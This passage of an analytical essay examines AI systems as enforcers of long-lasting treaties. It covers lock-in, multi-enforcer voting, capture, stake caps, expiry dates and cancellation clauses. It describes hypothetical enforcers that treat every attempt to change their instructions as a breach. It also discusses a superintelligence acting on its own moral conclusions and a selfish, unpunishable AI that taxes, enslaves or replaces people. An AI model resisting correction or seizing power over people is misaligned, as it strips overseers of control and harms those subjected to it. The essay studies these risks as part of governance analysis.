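| Coups and revolts | Soldiers joined plotters or let them succeed | Loyal AI would do the soldiers' work |

Some of these causes may matter less than they seem. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. But a regime that removed all four causes at once would have few obvious ways to end. Most natural disasters that threaten civilisation do so by filling the sky with dust, and AI systems could survive that by using power sources that don't need sunlight.

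Forethought is especially confident that a society on Earth could stay stable for millions of years. It also thinks it more likely than not that one could last for trillions, unless it met aliens. These are claims about what would be possible if people learned to give AI the goals they intended, not predictions that anyone will do it.

People could end up with a permanent enforcer without deciding to have one. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution could at first invest just enough in stability to last a few decades, then add more later. For example, two countries might build an enforcer to get them through a dangerous 30 years, then make it slightly harder to remove each time somebody attacked it. Without any treaty requiring it, they would have created lock-in, a state in which an important feature of the long-term future becomes very hard to change.

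That matters most for deals people make before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought mentions the vouchers for shares of national wealth that Russia gave its citizens in the 1990s. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold the vouchers almost immediately for tiny sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Russians could still earn wages afterward, but if AI does nearly all the work, people who sign away their share of the future may have no way to earn it back.

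A bad moral bargain could be even harder to undo. Suppose two governments ban digital minds that suffer, and define suffering by a scientific test. Fifty years later, researchers find that the test misses most suffering. The governments could amend an ordinary treaty, but an enforcer that treats every attempt to change its instructions as a breach would keep permitting the suffering that the test misses and punish anyone who tried to change the test.

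### Why some people want a strong, lasting enforcer

Some protections are useful only if they last. If a ban on a weapon that could end civilisation has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting 500 years is less than 1 percent. Risk accumulates in the same way for a minority that has given up its claims elsewhere in exchange for a guarantee that it can live as it likes on one planet. If the majority can reopen that guarantee at every election, it will probably break the guarantee eventually.

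*AGI and Lock-in* argues that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from taking over permanently. It suggests that institutions could resist all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Hurwicz's voters could then remain the highest guardians, if the enforcer counted their votes honestly and obeyed the result.

A lasting treaty could also spare both sides the damage of a war. MacAskill thinks this would make some AI-enforced treaties desirable to both countries, though he says they needn't last indefinitely.

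OscarD, a commenter on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, went further and proposed that the United States and China jointly build a single superintelligence. Each country would have some influence over its decisions, a bit like parties in a parliament. OscarD worries that two powers spreading into space might fight, threaten each other or waste resources in a race. Moral trades would also be easier inside one AI that weighed both sides' values than between two AIs that had to bargain.

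In OscarD's preferred version, the AI would study both Western and Chinese texts and then act on its own moral conclusions. Each government presumably thinks a fair process would prove it right, so each might expect to gain. This is a clever way to reach agreement, but at least one government would be disappointed, and by then it would have no independent power to object. The plan also depends entirely on getting one design right. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, replied that if the two countries could cooperate this well, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until people broadly agreed that they knew how to do it safely.

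### Would a selfish monopolist hold back?

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) argues that even an AI that cared nothing for people might treat them tolerably. He imagines an AI that wants zinc and is too powerful for anyone to punish or escape. It can seize everything people have, but they will then produce much less. Or it can take a share each year, like a tax, and leave them enough to make further work worthwhile.

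Suppose seizing everything brings the AI 100 now and 10 in each later year, while taxing brings 30 every year. Rebecca faced the same kind of choice in her repeated deal with Christopher, so the same condition applies. Taxing is at least as good when the discount factor δ is at least

(100 − 30)/(100 − 10),

or about 0.78. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be patient enough. A patient ruler might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate, because people who trusted it would produce more.

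The result depends on several assumptions:

- People can still make something the AI wants. Thompson argues that even an AI that was better at mining zinc might leave that job to people and spend its own effort on harder problems.
- Seizing everything reduces what people produce later.
- The AI cares enough about the future and pursues its goals efficiently.

The first assumption seems the weakest. People need land, food and energy, and an AI might get more from those resources by using them for machines. If it could seize everything, replace the people and still collect 60 a year, taxing them would always be worse than seizing everything. A patient AI would then have even more reason to get rid of the people.

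Thompson accepts that such a ruler might enslave people, though he thinks it would avoid needless cruelty because torture lowers output. This reason for restraint wouldn't protect a hen or a digital mind that produces nothing the ruler wants. It also gives an enforcer no reason to uphold Victoria's deal with Paul, unless people who trusted such deals would produce more.

Thompson's other results favour having more than one enforcer. In his model, when people can move some of their production to a rival AI, each AI has to limit what it takes or lose that production. People do best when they can still punish an AI for stealing, worse when they can only move production to a rival, and worst when they can do neither.

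### Enforcers that have to agree

The two countries could build three enforcers and act only when enough of them agreed that there had been a breach. Suppose each one catches 90 percent of breaches and wrongly accuses 2 percent of honest parties, and cheating gains a party 100. If the three make their mistakes independently, the voting rule has these effects:

| Who must agree to punish | Breaches caught | Honest parties punished | Smallest bond that works | Captured enforcers needed to frame someone | Captured enforcers needed to excuse a breach |
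|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single enforcer | 90% | 2% | 114 | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 5.9% | 106 | 1 | 3 |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.12% | 103 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.001% | 137 | 3 | 1 |

Requiring two of the three to agree is the best rule here. It protects honest parties and also strengthens the threat, because a breach is more likely to bring a penalty. Requiring all three to agree protects the innocent slightly better, but a country could then cheat freely after capturing just one.

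Shared faults undo much of this. Let *c* be the chance that one fault misleads all three enforcers at once, and *e* the chance that each errs by itself when that doesn't happen. A two-out-of-three vote then gives the wrong answer with probability

*c* + (1 − *c*)(3*e*² − 2*e*³).

The next table keeps each enforcer's own error rates the same and changes only how many of its errors come from shared faults.

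| Share of errors that come from shared faults | Breaches missed by the vote | Honest parties punished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| One third | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| Two thirds | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| All | 10% | 2% |

When a third of the errors are shared, the vote punishes six times as many honest parties as it would if the errors were independent. A one-third share may be realistic. In Arbel and Hoffman's test on 119 contracts, each of the six models was wrong on roughly 15, and all six were wrong on 5, about a third of a typical model's errors.

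The countries could use different developers, training data, chips and sources of evidence so that their enforcers fail in different ways. But enforcers that reason differently will also disagree more often about what words like "cruelty" mean, and every disagreement delays or prevents the penalty. A rival that needs only a few weeks to win a war might count on that delay.

It also matters who controls the third enforcer. If each country trusts only the enforcer it built, the third decides every dispute, and capturing it becomes as valuable as capturing a single enforcer would be. The countries could instead have five enforcers, or choose at random which three hear each case.

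The enforcers could also watch one another, as in Hurwicz's circle of guards. He says the circle works if the watching makes each guard honest. Copies of one model might overlook the same faults, so the circle needs enforcers with different designs. The two countries could also give inspectors a personal reason to expose a corrupt enforcer, such as a large reward for finding faults. Hurwicz mentions officials who set up a sting against colleagues who took bribes, partly because success helped their careers.

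### Narrow powers and capped stakes

Forethought suggests limiting a deal to certain kinds of resources, which would allow the parties to give the enforcer fewer powers. For example, an enforcer that controls only the launch sites for spacecraft would be of little use to a tyrant on Earth. But an enforcer with narrower powers depends more on peace in the areas it doesn't cover. A country could keep a treaty on space while building an army that would later let it seize the launch sites.

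Forethought also suggests that early deals could settle who owns future resources but not how the owners use them. This limit would prevent some terrible commitments, but it would also rule out many of the moral trades people might want most, such as giving up star systems in exchange for a promise never to create digital minds that suffer.

A cap on stakes limits the damage from any one bad decision. Forethought gives the example of letting nobody stake more than 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. How much the parties lose from a cap depends on what they value. In Ava and Ben's bet about moral philosophy, Ava valued resources linearly, and the full bet raised her expected score by about 495. With a 10 percent cap, the gain would be only about 49.

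The two sides lose much less from the cap when each extra unit is worth less to them than the one before. In Forethought's example of the United States and China, each side values an even chance at the full 10,000 units only as much as a guaranteed 100. If the winner had to give the loser a tenth, the winner would have 9,000 and the loser 1,001, and each side would value the gamble as much as a guaranteed 3,000. An even split would give each side 5,000, so the capped deal provides a large part of the gain from an even split.

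The capped deal would also be easier to enforce. A country certain to win would gain little by refusing to hand over a tenth, so about a 1 percent chance of ruin would deter it, compared with about 8 percent for the even split. For two great powers that don't trust their enforcer very much, a modest transfer may be a better first treaty than an equal division of everything.

### Expiry dates

The parties could also sign for a limited time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. Forethought says this was partly because the countries didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be, and that the provision may have made the treaty possible.

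If the agreement has an expiry date, a mistake in it lasts only until then instead of forever. But the next agreement will depend on who is stronger when the old one expires. Suppose the United States and China agree to share equally for 20 years and then bargain again. When they do, each gets as much as it could expect without a deal, plus half of whatever is left.

| Leader's chance of winning at renewal | Leader gets | Other side gets | Guaranteed amount worth the same at signing |
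|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 6,989 | 3,011 | 4,587 |
| 99% | 9,560 | 440 | 2,052 |

The last column assumes that each side is equally likely to become the leader. A deal with an expiry date is worth only slightly less than a permanent one if neither country gets very far ahead, but it can be worth less than half as much if one does. Even then, it is worth about twenty times as much as no deal.

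These figures leave out the race to be stronger when the treaty comes up for renewal. Forethought warns that both sides might spend the treaty's last years building up their strength, and that the treaty could collapse early as a result. Keeping the old terms in force until both sides accept new ones would reduce the incentive to race, but it would also let whichever side benefited from a mistake in the terms keep that mistake in place permanently. The parties could let the ban on attacking each other continue by default, and let promises about poorly understood subjects, such as digital minds, lapse unless both sides renewed them.

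### Ways out of a bad deal

Courts already release people from some contracts signed under duress or because of a serious mistake. Forethought suggests going further with early deals about the future by letting the parties agree to cancel a deal if a future AI model, chosen in advance, concludes that the deal was poorly conceived. The model would have to judge the deal by what the parties could have known when they signed, because the losing side of any bet will regret making it.

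Anyone who does badly out of a deal will want to claim that it was a mistake. Suppose the model wrongly releases 1 in 10 of those who ask. If asking is free, every loser will ask, and a tenth of sound deals will collapse. The parties could charge a fee to anyone whose request fails. To deter losers without a good case, the fee must be more than a ninth of what they would gain by getting out. But a fee that large could also stop a poor person with a good case from asking.

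A voluntary clause also does little for people like the Russians who sold their vouchers, because those who most need a way out are the least likely to ask for one. Forethought therefore considers making such clauses compulsory for some or all deals, especially those that commit future income. It also considers testing whether people understand what they are signing, though it admits people would disagree about how strict the test should be.

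In the discussion of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests making flexibility the main part of the deal. The parties would agree only on general principles of exchange and leave wiser people or AI systems to work out the terms later. This avoids many early mistakes, but two rivals can both accept "a fair exchange" while expecting very different terms, so neither knows what it has secured. Whoever later controlled the people or AI systems interpreting the principles would control the whole deal. Control of the model that decides whether to cancel a deal would give the same power, so that model would need as much protection from capture as the enforcer.

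Cancelling a deal helps only if people can still give back what they exchanged. The parties to a deal over a distant galaxy could leave it untouched for a century, until the time for objections had passed. But if a deal allowed someone to create a billion digital minds straight away, cancelling it later would not undo what had already happened to those minds.
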